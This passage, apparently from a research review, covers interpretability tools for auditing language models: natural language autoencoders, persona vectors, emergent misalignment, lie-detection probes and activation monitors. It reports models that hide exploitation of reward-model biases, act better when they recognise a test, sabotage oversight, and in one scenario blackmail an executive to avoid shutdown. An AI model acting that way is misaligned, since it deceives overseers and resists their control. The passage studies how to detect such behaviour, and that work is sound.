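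Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether NLAs could help find a hidden motive. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on made-up documents about an Oxford study. The study supposedly listed 52 biases in *reward models*, which score a language model's answers during training. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. For instance, it put chocolate in recipes because reward models supposedly gave such recipes higher scores.

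The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. To win, it had to discover that the target knew about these biases and was exploiting them, which is harder than noticing a single habit such as adding chocolate to recipes. Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA won 12–15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders had features for particular habits, but none for the idea that connected them.

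Most audits with an NLA still failed, and the NLA's benefit depended on the setting. When agents could search the pretraining text, which contained the made-up documents, they did well without an NLA, and adding one didn't help. The text from NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models in general.

The researchers built the NLA from the misaligned model, so the verbalizer had also learned about the Oxford study and may have added some of that knowledge when describing the activations. This hardly matters to an auditor who wants to know what the model has learned, but it makes the descriptions weaker evidence that the idea of reward-model bias was active when the model wrote the recipe.

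### Whether a good reconstruction makes a description true

Šekrst and Geld's main objection is that reconstruction tests whether a description identifies an activation, not whether it explains what the activation does. They imagine describing a state as active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first part, in which case the reconstruction would be just as good if the second part were false or missing.

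Denamganaï proved a related result, that no reconstruction score, however high, can guarantee that a reader will learn the truth from the descriptions. Suppose that a verbalizer swapped the words "dog" and "cat" in its descriptions, and the reconstructor swapped them back. The reconstructions would be as good as before, but the descriptions would mislead a person reading them.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often descriptions are wrong about the text the model had read, the one thing that is easy to check. A language model split the descriptions for Opus 4.6 into separate claims and compared them with the text. According to the forum post *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, 64% of claims about the theme were right, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about details. The errors were usually related to the passage's subject. For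 example, for a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA named a real collection of such records that the passage didn't mention.

They also deleted claims one at a time. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, which suggests that training should discourage false claims. Yet the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. Šekrst and Geld point out that, in the same experiment, deleting a related false claim did more harm than deleting an unrelated false claim. A false detail on the right subject still helps the reconstructor, so training does little to discourage it.

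The forum post tests how much the descriptions depend on the warm start. Its authors trained two NLAs for the small model Qwen2.5-7B, one on ordinary summaries and one on summaries that they had told Claude to make false:

| Warm start | Variance explained after training | Claims judged true after the warm start | Claims judged true after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
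| False summaries | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The reconstructions were nearly as good when almost every claim in the summaries was false. One likely reason is that even the false summaries quoted the last word of the text correctly. An NLA whose warm start used only the part of each summary about the last word reached 0.67. Reinforcement learning did remove some irrelevant material. When researchers added a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to every summary, it disappeared from the descriptions after about an eighth of the training.

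These NLAs were much less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6 and were trained on less data than Anthropic's NLA for Qwen. But larger tests had similar results. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) examined the four NLAs that Anthropic released for other companies' open models. For each NLA, more than 75% of the claims in its descriptions either had no support in the source text or contradicted it. One description gave three wrong names for a musician whose real name appeared in the text as Di'Jonn Grizzell. When Lek and colleagues trained three NLAs themselves, unsupported claims became more common as the reconstructions improved.

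In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) replaced individual claims in a Qwen NLA's descriptions with false ones. Only about 2% of the specific claims clearly affected the reconstruction. The true figure is probably higher, because the test often missed information that the activation was known to contain. Still, the result fits the others in that the reconstructor relies mainly on the general subject and the last few words, so the verbalizer can make up the rest with little effect on the reconstruction.

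### What a reader can learn from the descriptions

Inaccurate descriptions can still be informative. Lek and colleagues gave a language model only the descriptions from the released NLAs and asked it to choose the real continuation of the text from ten options. It was right at least 96% of the time.

Bazzani and Mossing found in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) that descriptions of a model's activations can reveal things the model fails to report. They asked Qwen3-8B to guess the native language of people who had written essays in English, the period of a book and the age of a blogger. With almost all of the 32 question wordings they tried, Qwen did better when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, could infer far more from the text alone, but people who audit the most capable model available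 have no stronger model to use.

The NLA's descriptions were much better for working out which conversation an activation came from than for telling a true account of that conversation from a similar false one. Denamganaï wrote a correct summary of each conversation and several versions with one or two claims changed, then had a language model rank them. On a scale where 0% is the score with evidence from the wrong conversation and 100% is a perfect ranking, rankings based on the conversation itself scored 92–100%. Rankings based on the NLA's descriptions scored 12% for one model and about 25% for another.

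Descriptions also seldom explain *why* a model did something. Denamganaï gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint in the prompt to see whether the hint had caused the answer. A linear probe could detect from the activations whether it had, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied a wider range of behaviour, first confirming by experiment which changes to a prompt would alter a model's response. The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but explicitly connected them as cause and effect in only 0.6% of cases.

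More training doesn't reliably help. Bazzani and Mossing found that all the abilities they tracked improved during the first fifth of training. After that, the reconstructions kept getting better, but the descriptions became worse at revealing a book's period or the method behind a mathematical answer.

### Better rewards and independent checks

Rewarding accuracy directly can reduce invented details. Bazzani and Mossing had a language model check claims against the text during a short final stage of training, and the share of accurate claims rose substantially. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague, since a vague claim is less likely to be wrong. The reward covers only claims about the text and its likely continuation, so claims about the model's reasoning neither raise nor lower it.

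Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task instead. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and a description correctly indicates that it is one of the first two. The average of those two is (0, 0), the same as the average of all four, so the reconstructor's best guess is no closer on average than it would be without the description. The description therefore earns no reward, even though it rules out half the possibilities.

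*Flow-NLA* also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and trains it to remove the noise. If the copy lies between (1, 0) and (0, 1), the description is rewarded for helping the reconstructor identify the right one. In three models, this kept much of the gain in useful information, and unsupported claims increased less than under ordinary training. But the method still rewards descriptions that help predict the activation, so a false claim that helps can survive.

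Claims about a model's reasoning need evidence from outside the NLA. In one case, a calculation tool was rigged to return 492, but Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer, 491, as though the tool had returned it. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out 491 and was relying on that answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed this with a separate method that traces how features affect the output. They found that features for "ends with 91" were active while the model was still reading the problem.

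Šekrst and Geld propose making such checks routine. A researcher would edit the part of a description that explains what a state does, as in the rhyme experiment. If the edit doesn't change the reconstruction, the reconstruction score doesn't support that part. If it does, the researcher can steer the model with the difference between the original and edited reconstructions and see whether it behaves as the edited description predicts. They also want descriptions to separate what identifies a state from what explains it, and to mark untested explanations as hypotheses.

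A probe can also check a description, because it reads the activation without going through the verbalizer. Dingeto trained a small model, Pythia-160M, to keep chosen facts about its input easy to read from its activations, then used new probes to judge claims about those facts. The probes ranked a true claim above a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% for a model without this training. When an adversary rewrote the descriptions to include false claims that barely lowered the reconstruction score, accuracy was 95% for the trained model and 51% for the other. However, researchers have to choose the facts before training the model, so this check would not have covered something unexpected, such as Claude's representation of its user as Russian.

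## Whether knowing the representations helps to predict behaviour

Researchers disagree about how often a reading of a model's activations reveals something that people could not learn by watching what the model does.

One side holds that internal states reveal what a model would do in untested situations. Tests cover only a small sample of the situations a model will meet, and a model that detects a test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere. If the same internal state underlies misconduct in many situations, finding it in one gives warning of misconduct in the others.

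Others argue that watching a model's outputs and reading its written reasoning takes fewer resources than studying its representations, and usually predicts behaviour just as well. Many models write out a *chain of thought* before they act, and a second language model can read it along with the rest of the output. This doesn't require access to the first model's weights, and a person can check any passage the second model flags.

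The dispute covers three tasks that are easy to confuse: *predicting* behaviour before it happens, *detecting* it in a particular run, and *changing* it. A representation that helps to detect a behaviour may not help to predict or change it. Similarly, a direction that works for steering a model may be of little use for predicting what the model does when it isn't steered.

### Emotions and character traits

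In 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic reported that steering a model along directions for emotion concepts changes its behaviour. This is good evidence that the directions influence what the model does, but using them to predict what it will do is harder. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the same directions encode an emotion whether it belongs to the user, a character in a story or the Assistant, the character a chat model plays. A high reading for desperation might therefore mean only that the user is desperate.

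In 2025, Chen and colleagues described *persona vectors*, which are directions that represent character traits, such as a tendency to flatter. To find one, researchers prompt a model to show the trait and then to avoid it, average the activations over each set of responses, and subtract one average from the other. The vector can help to forecast the effect of *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. Researchers measure how far the activations for the training responses extend along the vector, and subtract the figure for the model's own responses to the same prompts. If the training responses average 1.4 and the model's own average 0.2, the difference is 1.2, and training should push the model towards the trait. Researchers can make this forecast before fine-tuning the model, which lets them remove problematic examples first.

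These directions also seem to be lasting parts of a model. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted them at different points in a model's initial training on text, and vectors from early in that training still steered the finished chat model.

There is a rival forecast that uses only behaviour. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers fine-tuned models to show a trait in one subject area and measured how often the trait appeared in others. The two rates often followed a simple rule:

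z(rate in the new area) ≈ a + b × z(rate in the training area)

Here z converts a percentage to a position on the bell curve, so that 16% becomes −1, 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. If a = −1 and b = 1 for some pair of subjects, a model that shows the trait in 84% of answers about the training subject should show it in 50% of answers about the new one. A model that shows it in 50% of answers about the training subject should show it in 16% about the new one.

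Using this rule requires fine-tuning a model first, whereas a persona vector needs only the data. But the rule doesn't require access to activations. The behavioural method may be enough for finding out how far a trait has spread in an existing model.

### Broad misconduct after narrow training

Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called *emergent misalignment*. People would not ordinarily expect training on code to have this effect, so it is a good case for asking whether internal representations explain more than behaviour does.

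Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI studied the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. They then gave each model 44 prompts that might bring out malicious answers. One model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

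Wang and colleagues looked for an internal cause of the misconduct using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They took the 1,000 features whose activity on the test prompts had risen most after fine-tuning, steered GPT-4o with each, and kept the ten that controlled misconduct most strongly. The strongest was active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models. They suggest that a model learns many characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, who also behave badly in other ways.

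The feature's average activity also separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one, even when they measured it on a single prompt.

The best evidence that representations help to predict behaviour came from training models on mixtures of good and bad examples. Activity in the toxic persona feature rose substantially when only 5% of the examples were bad, although the model still scored 0% on the main behavioural test. Mild misconduct appeared when 25% of the health advice examples or 75% of the code examples were bad. In another experiment, the feature was more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model also scored 0% on the main test, but other tests showed that it had become more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight.

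This supports using internal features as an early warning, with some qualifications. The models trained on 5% bad data may have been harmless, in which case the feature showed a shift towards misalignment rather than hidden misconduct. A larger behavioural test might also have found rare malicious answers. Wang and colleagues also chose the feature using models they already knew were misaligned. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona feature was still among the top 100, but someone would have had to recognise its importance.

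Written reasoning also gave some warning. When Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for bad answers, its chain of thought sometimes mentioned playing a "bad boy persona". They describe their study as a relatively easy audit because the misconduct was already known, was common and resulted from brief training.

Controlling a behaviour with a direction also does not establish why the behaviour occurs. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, removed a set of persona directions from a 14-billion-parameter model throughout fine-tuning. The share of malicious answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing random directions made no difference. But the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in the training data, so the intervention may have blocked that learning rather than its spread to other subjects.

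Nadaf had more success with forecasting, since the effect of the first training step predicted how a measure of misalignment would change over as many as 375 steps. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) offers a partly different explanation of emergent misalignment, in which harmful training also damages the model's ability to tell characters apart. Steering towards a malicious character can work whether or not this explanation is correct.

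### Removing a model's suspicion of a test

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic's existing behavioural tests were unreliable for Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the model had become much better at recognising them. Its misconduct rate on these tests was 0%, but rose to about 8% when Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for test recognition.

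Gurnee and colleagues repeated the idea in 2026 with the J-lens, which finds a direction for each word the model might say. In their scenario, Sonnet 4.5 works as an assistant with access to a company's email. From the emails, it learns of one executive's affair and of that person's plan to shut it down that day. They ablated the directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation", then ran each of six versions of the prompt 30 times:

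| | Without ablation | With ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning states that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempts at blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 (7%) |

Zero attempts in 180 runs would be unsurprising even if the true rate were 1%, but a rise to 13 is too large to be explained by chance. With the directions removed, the model treated the shutdown as real and sometimes reasoned that blackmail was its only option. In most runs it still declined because it considered blackmail wrong, so its restraint did not depend only on suspecting a test.

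In most of the original runs, the model wrote down its suspicion that it was being tested, so a text monitor would have detected it. The monitor could not have shown how the model would act without that suspicion. A behavioural way to find out is to write more convincing tests, as Anthropic's researchers did with eleven of their evaluations, but this takes more work and a very perceptive model may still recognise the tests.

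The 7% comes from an altered model in an invented company, and nobody has compared it with the unaltered model's behaviour in a real situation of the same kind, so it is not yet a confirmed forecast. The result does show that the 0% score was an unreliable guide to what the model is capable of choosing.

### Training what a model would say if interrupted

Stronger evidence is a prediction that follows from a theory about representations and that few people would have made from behaviour alone. Gurnee and colleagues argue that a model reasons with representations of things it could say. If so, training it to say something different when asked to reflect should also change its behaviour when it isn't asked to reflect.

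They tested this with *counterfactual reflection training* on Claude Haiku 4.5. They took ten thousand tasks from the model's ordinary training, let it work on each, and stopped it partway through, either after it had done something undesirable or just before it had the chance. They then inserted a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"

To produce the answers, the researchers showed the model twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave, and had it write a reflection on the task in its own words. They then removed the principles and trained the model only on the reflections. No training example showed the model completing a task more honestly.

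The training nevertheless improved the model's behaviour when it worked without interruption. After training, words such as "ethical" and "honest" appeared in J-lens readouts during the tasks, and ablating the representations of these words largely undid the improvement.

Training a model on ethical writing of any kind may improve its conduct, which would be a simpler explanation for part of this. The ablation result makes this less likely to be the full explanation, because it connects the improvement to the representations that the theory identified. The evidence would be stronger if the same ablation had little effect on a model that had learned good conduct from ordinary examples. Without that result, removing the representation of "honest" might harm honest behaviour however the model learned it.

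### Probes for truth and lies

Probes for truth have a poor record, although lying should be an ideal case for reading activations, because the same sentence can be a lie from one model and sincere from another. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann tested two methods for reading from activations whether a model takes a statement to be true. The probes did not generalise even in basic ways, such as from plain statements to negated ones.

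Later tests suggest that many such probes learn properties that merely accompany truth in their training examples. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight published probes on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist, and many of the probes failed to flag the falsehoods. The researchers then built three sets of examples in which true answers tended to lack a property that usually accompanies truth, such as the model obeying its instructions or the response being probable. Many probes followed that property rather than truth.

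*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that a probe can fail even when the model has the information. Suppose a model always gives the answer its instructions call for, and that answer is false in every example used to train the probe. "True" and "not what the instructions call for" then describe the same answers, so the probe can't learn the difference from such examples, however many there are. It may fail on new examples even though another linear probe could read the truth from the same activations.

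A more basic difficulty is knowing when a model is lying. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the model believes it is false. Researchers often test lie detectors on *model organisms*, models deliberately trained to misbehave in a known way. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of these and found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. A model trained to call the sky green may have come to believe it, or may produce the words automatically.

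They therefore trained 13 model organisms whose chain of thought reveals their hidden belief. One believes that the user is female. This belief appears in its reasoning when it must choose gendered endings in a French translation, but if the user asks about their gender, it replies that it doesn't have that information.

Two activation probes and a detector based on answer probabilities worked fairly well on models prompted to lie, with median balanced accuracies of 0.81–0.85. On models trained to lie, the medians fell to 0.50–0.65. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest answers, so guessing scores 0.50. A language model that read the chain of thought scored 0.82, but this comparison favours it because Cooney and colleagues had selected models whose reasoning reveals their beliefs.

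They consider it plausible that lie detectors will be one useful tool among many (the weak hope), but think that detectors able to support confident claims about what a model believes (the strong hope) are well out of reach. They also found a calibration error in the code for an influential deception probe. The probe had been reported to catch at least 96% of lies with 1% false alarms, but the corrected figure was 73.2%.

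Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) got much better results in the same kind of setting four months later, in *Telling FIBS*. They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, half of which contained a statement that contradicted either information already given to the model or a fact that any competent model could state correctly. Their most powerful probe is a small transformer that reads many tokens and six layers at once.

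In another test, two model organisms denied having the same hidden goal. One had the goal and was lying, while the other was telling the truth. With the chain of thought removed, nothing in the transcripts showed which was which. The probe achieved an *AUROC* of 99.5%, meaning that a randomly chosen lie had a 99.5% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen true denial. Guessing would give 50%.

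This is the clearest example of activations containing information that no reader could find in the text. The probe might be detecting a goal the model was trained on, whether or not the model is lying about it. That is less likely because the probe was trained mainly on unrelated falsehoods. Testing it on a model that has the goal and admits it would check this directly.

A detector with a high AUROC can still raise too many false alarms. At one threshold, this probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. If one denial in a thousand were a lie, it would raise about 32 false alarms for every lie it caught.

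### Activation monitors and text monitors

In research, reading text takes less work than using a probe, but in everyday use it takes more computation. A text monitor is a second language model that has to process the whole transcript, while a probe adds a small calculation to activations the first model has already computed. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) argues for monitors that can run throughout an interaction with little extra computation, and lists earlier probes from OpenAI and for Google's Gemini. Before a probe can be used, developers have to collect labelled examples and train a new probe for each model.

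Hollinsworth and colleagues compared the two kinds of monitor on *agents*, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Each agent had an ordinary task, and some also had instructions to complete a harmful side task without the user noticing. After every action, the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and recorded how much the probe's score differed between the answers "Yes" and "No". The text monitors read the actions and gave each step a suspicion score from 0 to 100. These are the AUROC figures for the best monitor of each kind:

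| Collection of tasks | Activation probe | Text monitor without the agent's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena | 98.7% | 97.7% |
| BashArena | 98.0% | 97.6% |

The probes did slightly better, and the researchers estimated that the text monitors cost orders of magnitude more to run. But they had withheld the agent's chain of thought from the text monitors, in case future models stop writing useful ones. The text monitors also weren't given the agent's system prompt, while the probes used activations from a model that had been given all its instructions. Some strong commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5, were missing from one of the main comparisons because they blocked too many requests. The results show that a probe can match a text monitor given only the agent's actions, but not that it would match one given everything the agent writes.

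Hollinsworth and colleagues summarise earlier comparisons, which had mixed results. Probes matched or beat text monitors at predicting from a chain of thought whether the response would be safe, and at detecting models that deliberately give false answers to harmful requests. In another study, an AI agent auditing models for hidden behaviour did no better with access to activations than without it.

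A probe could also succeed without detecting anything special about the computation that led to the behaviour. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, tested this with questions such as whether the writer of an online post was in the wrong. They added a hint about which answer the user preferred, and trained monitors to tell whether the hint had changed the model's answer. One monitor read the activations from the original run. Others read activations that the same model produced when it processed an altered version of the transcript afterwards:

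| What the monitor had to work with | AUROC across four models |
|---|---|
| Activations from the original run | 0.96–0.98 |
| The same text, replayed as one long user message | 0.95–0.97 |
| A paraphrase of the text | 0.87–0.91 |
| Only the difference between the model's scores for the two answers | 0.92–0.96 |

Using the original activations improved the monitor's AUROC by at most 0.014 over the best altered version. Most of the useful information was evidently in the text, or in how the model generally responds to such text. This doesn't show that a monitor using only the text would do as well, since every version used the activations of the model under study.

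The advantage was small on average but larger in some cases. Reading the original run helped most when paraphrasing the question changed the model's behaviour, which is when a summary of the text is least informative. It also helped when the monitor had to predict how the model would respond to a hint it had not yet seen. Oldfield and colleagues' results give some support to the idea that activations help with untested situations, but these situations closely resembled those in the monitor's training.

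Detecting misconduct accurately doesn't guarantee that acting on the alarm will help. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites a monitor with an AUROC of 0.94 that made agents less successful once it was allowed to intervene. An interruption can disrupt an agent that would have finished its task, and when the alarm is false, the interruption prevents no misconduct.

### Two laboratories change their priorities

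In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had turned away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes near-complete understanding as still far out of reach and proposes judging research by measurable progress on safety problems.

Sparse autoencoders were a large part of the reason. The team had spent much of 2024 measuring how well they balanced sparsity against accurate reconstruction, and came to doubt that these measures meant much. It learned more from testing them on practical tasks. The team had predicted that a probe built from a few autoencoder features would generalise better to new kinds of data than an ordinary probe, because its features were easier to interpret, but this was mostly false. Using autoencoders to make models forget chosen knowledge also worked poorly.

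These results are evidence against the way autoencoders divide up activations, but not against reading activations in general, since ordinary probes use the same activations. Autoencoders may still be useful for finding things that nobody thought to look for. Wang and colleagues used one to find the toxic persona feature, which they had not guessed existed.

The DeepMind team recommends trying the simplest methods first. The list in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* includes prompting and reading the chain of thought as well as steering and probing. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda used Anthropic's work on test recognition as an example, because simple steering had worked better there than more complex methods. One commenter on the announcement objected that nobody could have predicted how the most important scientific breakthroughs would be useful,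 so choosing projects by their expected benefit may lead people away from such breakthroughs.

A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. The team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into components. It now gives more attention to work that could help with safety within 18 months, including catching misconduct that a model never puts into words and finding out why models have misbehaved.

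Written reasoning may be getting less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this trend continues, text monitors will have less of their most useful evidence.

Lindsey makes a good case that people will need to read activations more, but this doesn't show that they can do it reliably. The same trend also makes activation methods harder to check. Cooney and colleagues used the chain of thought to establish what their models believed, which isn't possible when a model no longer writes its beliefs down. Oldfield and colleagues switched off written reasoning in their experiments, and the advantage of the original activations was still small.

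Both laboratories lowered their expectations of a complete explanation, but they continue to read and edit activations where a simple method works. Their decisions therefore give little support to the view that outputs alone are enough to predict behaviour.

### Forecasts that would decide the matter

Most of the evidence so far comes from researchers who knew what misconduct they were looking for. In a fairer test, two teams would publish forecasts of how a model will behave in certain situations before anyone tests it in them. One team would have the model's outputs, including any chain of thought, and a strong language model to analyse them. The other would have the same resources and budget, plus the model's activations. The situations should differ in kind from any that either team used to develop its methods.

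Each forecast would be a probability, and the usual penalty is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the behaviour occurred and 0 if it didn't. If an agent sabotages a task, a forecast of 0.7 has a penalty of 0.09 and a forecast of 0.4 has a penalty of 0.36. Over many cases, the difference in average penalty between forecasts made with and without access to the activations would measure how much that access improves prediction.

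*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes a small version of this comparison for lie detection. Some detectors receive only the transcript, others also receive the activations from one layer, and the researchers score all of them on kinds of lie that were absent from training. Researchers could compare persona vectors with the behavioural rule for the spread of traits in the same way, by using each to forecast the results of the same hundred fine-tuning runs. They could use trial runs with other data when applying the behavioural rule, but would count the resources those runs required against it.

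If the team with activations won only on familiar kinds of misconduct, and by a margin like Oldfield and colleagues' 0.014, most developers would do better to spend the money on text monitors and more realistic tests. If that team won clearly on situations unlike those it had trained on, especially where the other team had predicted good behaviour, the result would establish the main claim made for internal representations.

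Using representations to change behaviour needs a separate test, with ordinary training as the baseline. Wang and colleagues used the toxic persona feature to steer their malicious models back towards good behaviour. They also fine-tuned one of these models on about 120 examples of secure code, which removed nearly all of its malicious answers and required no knowledge of what the model represented.
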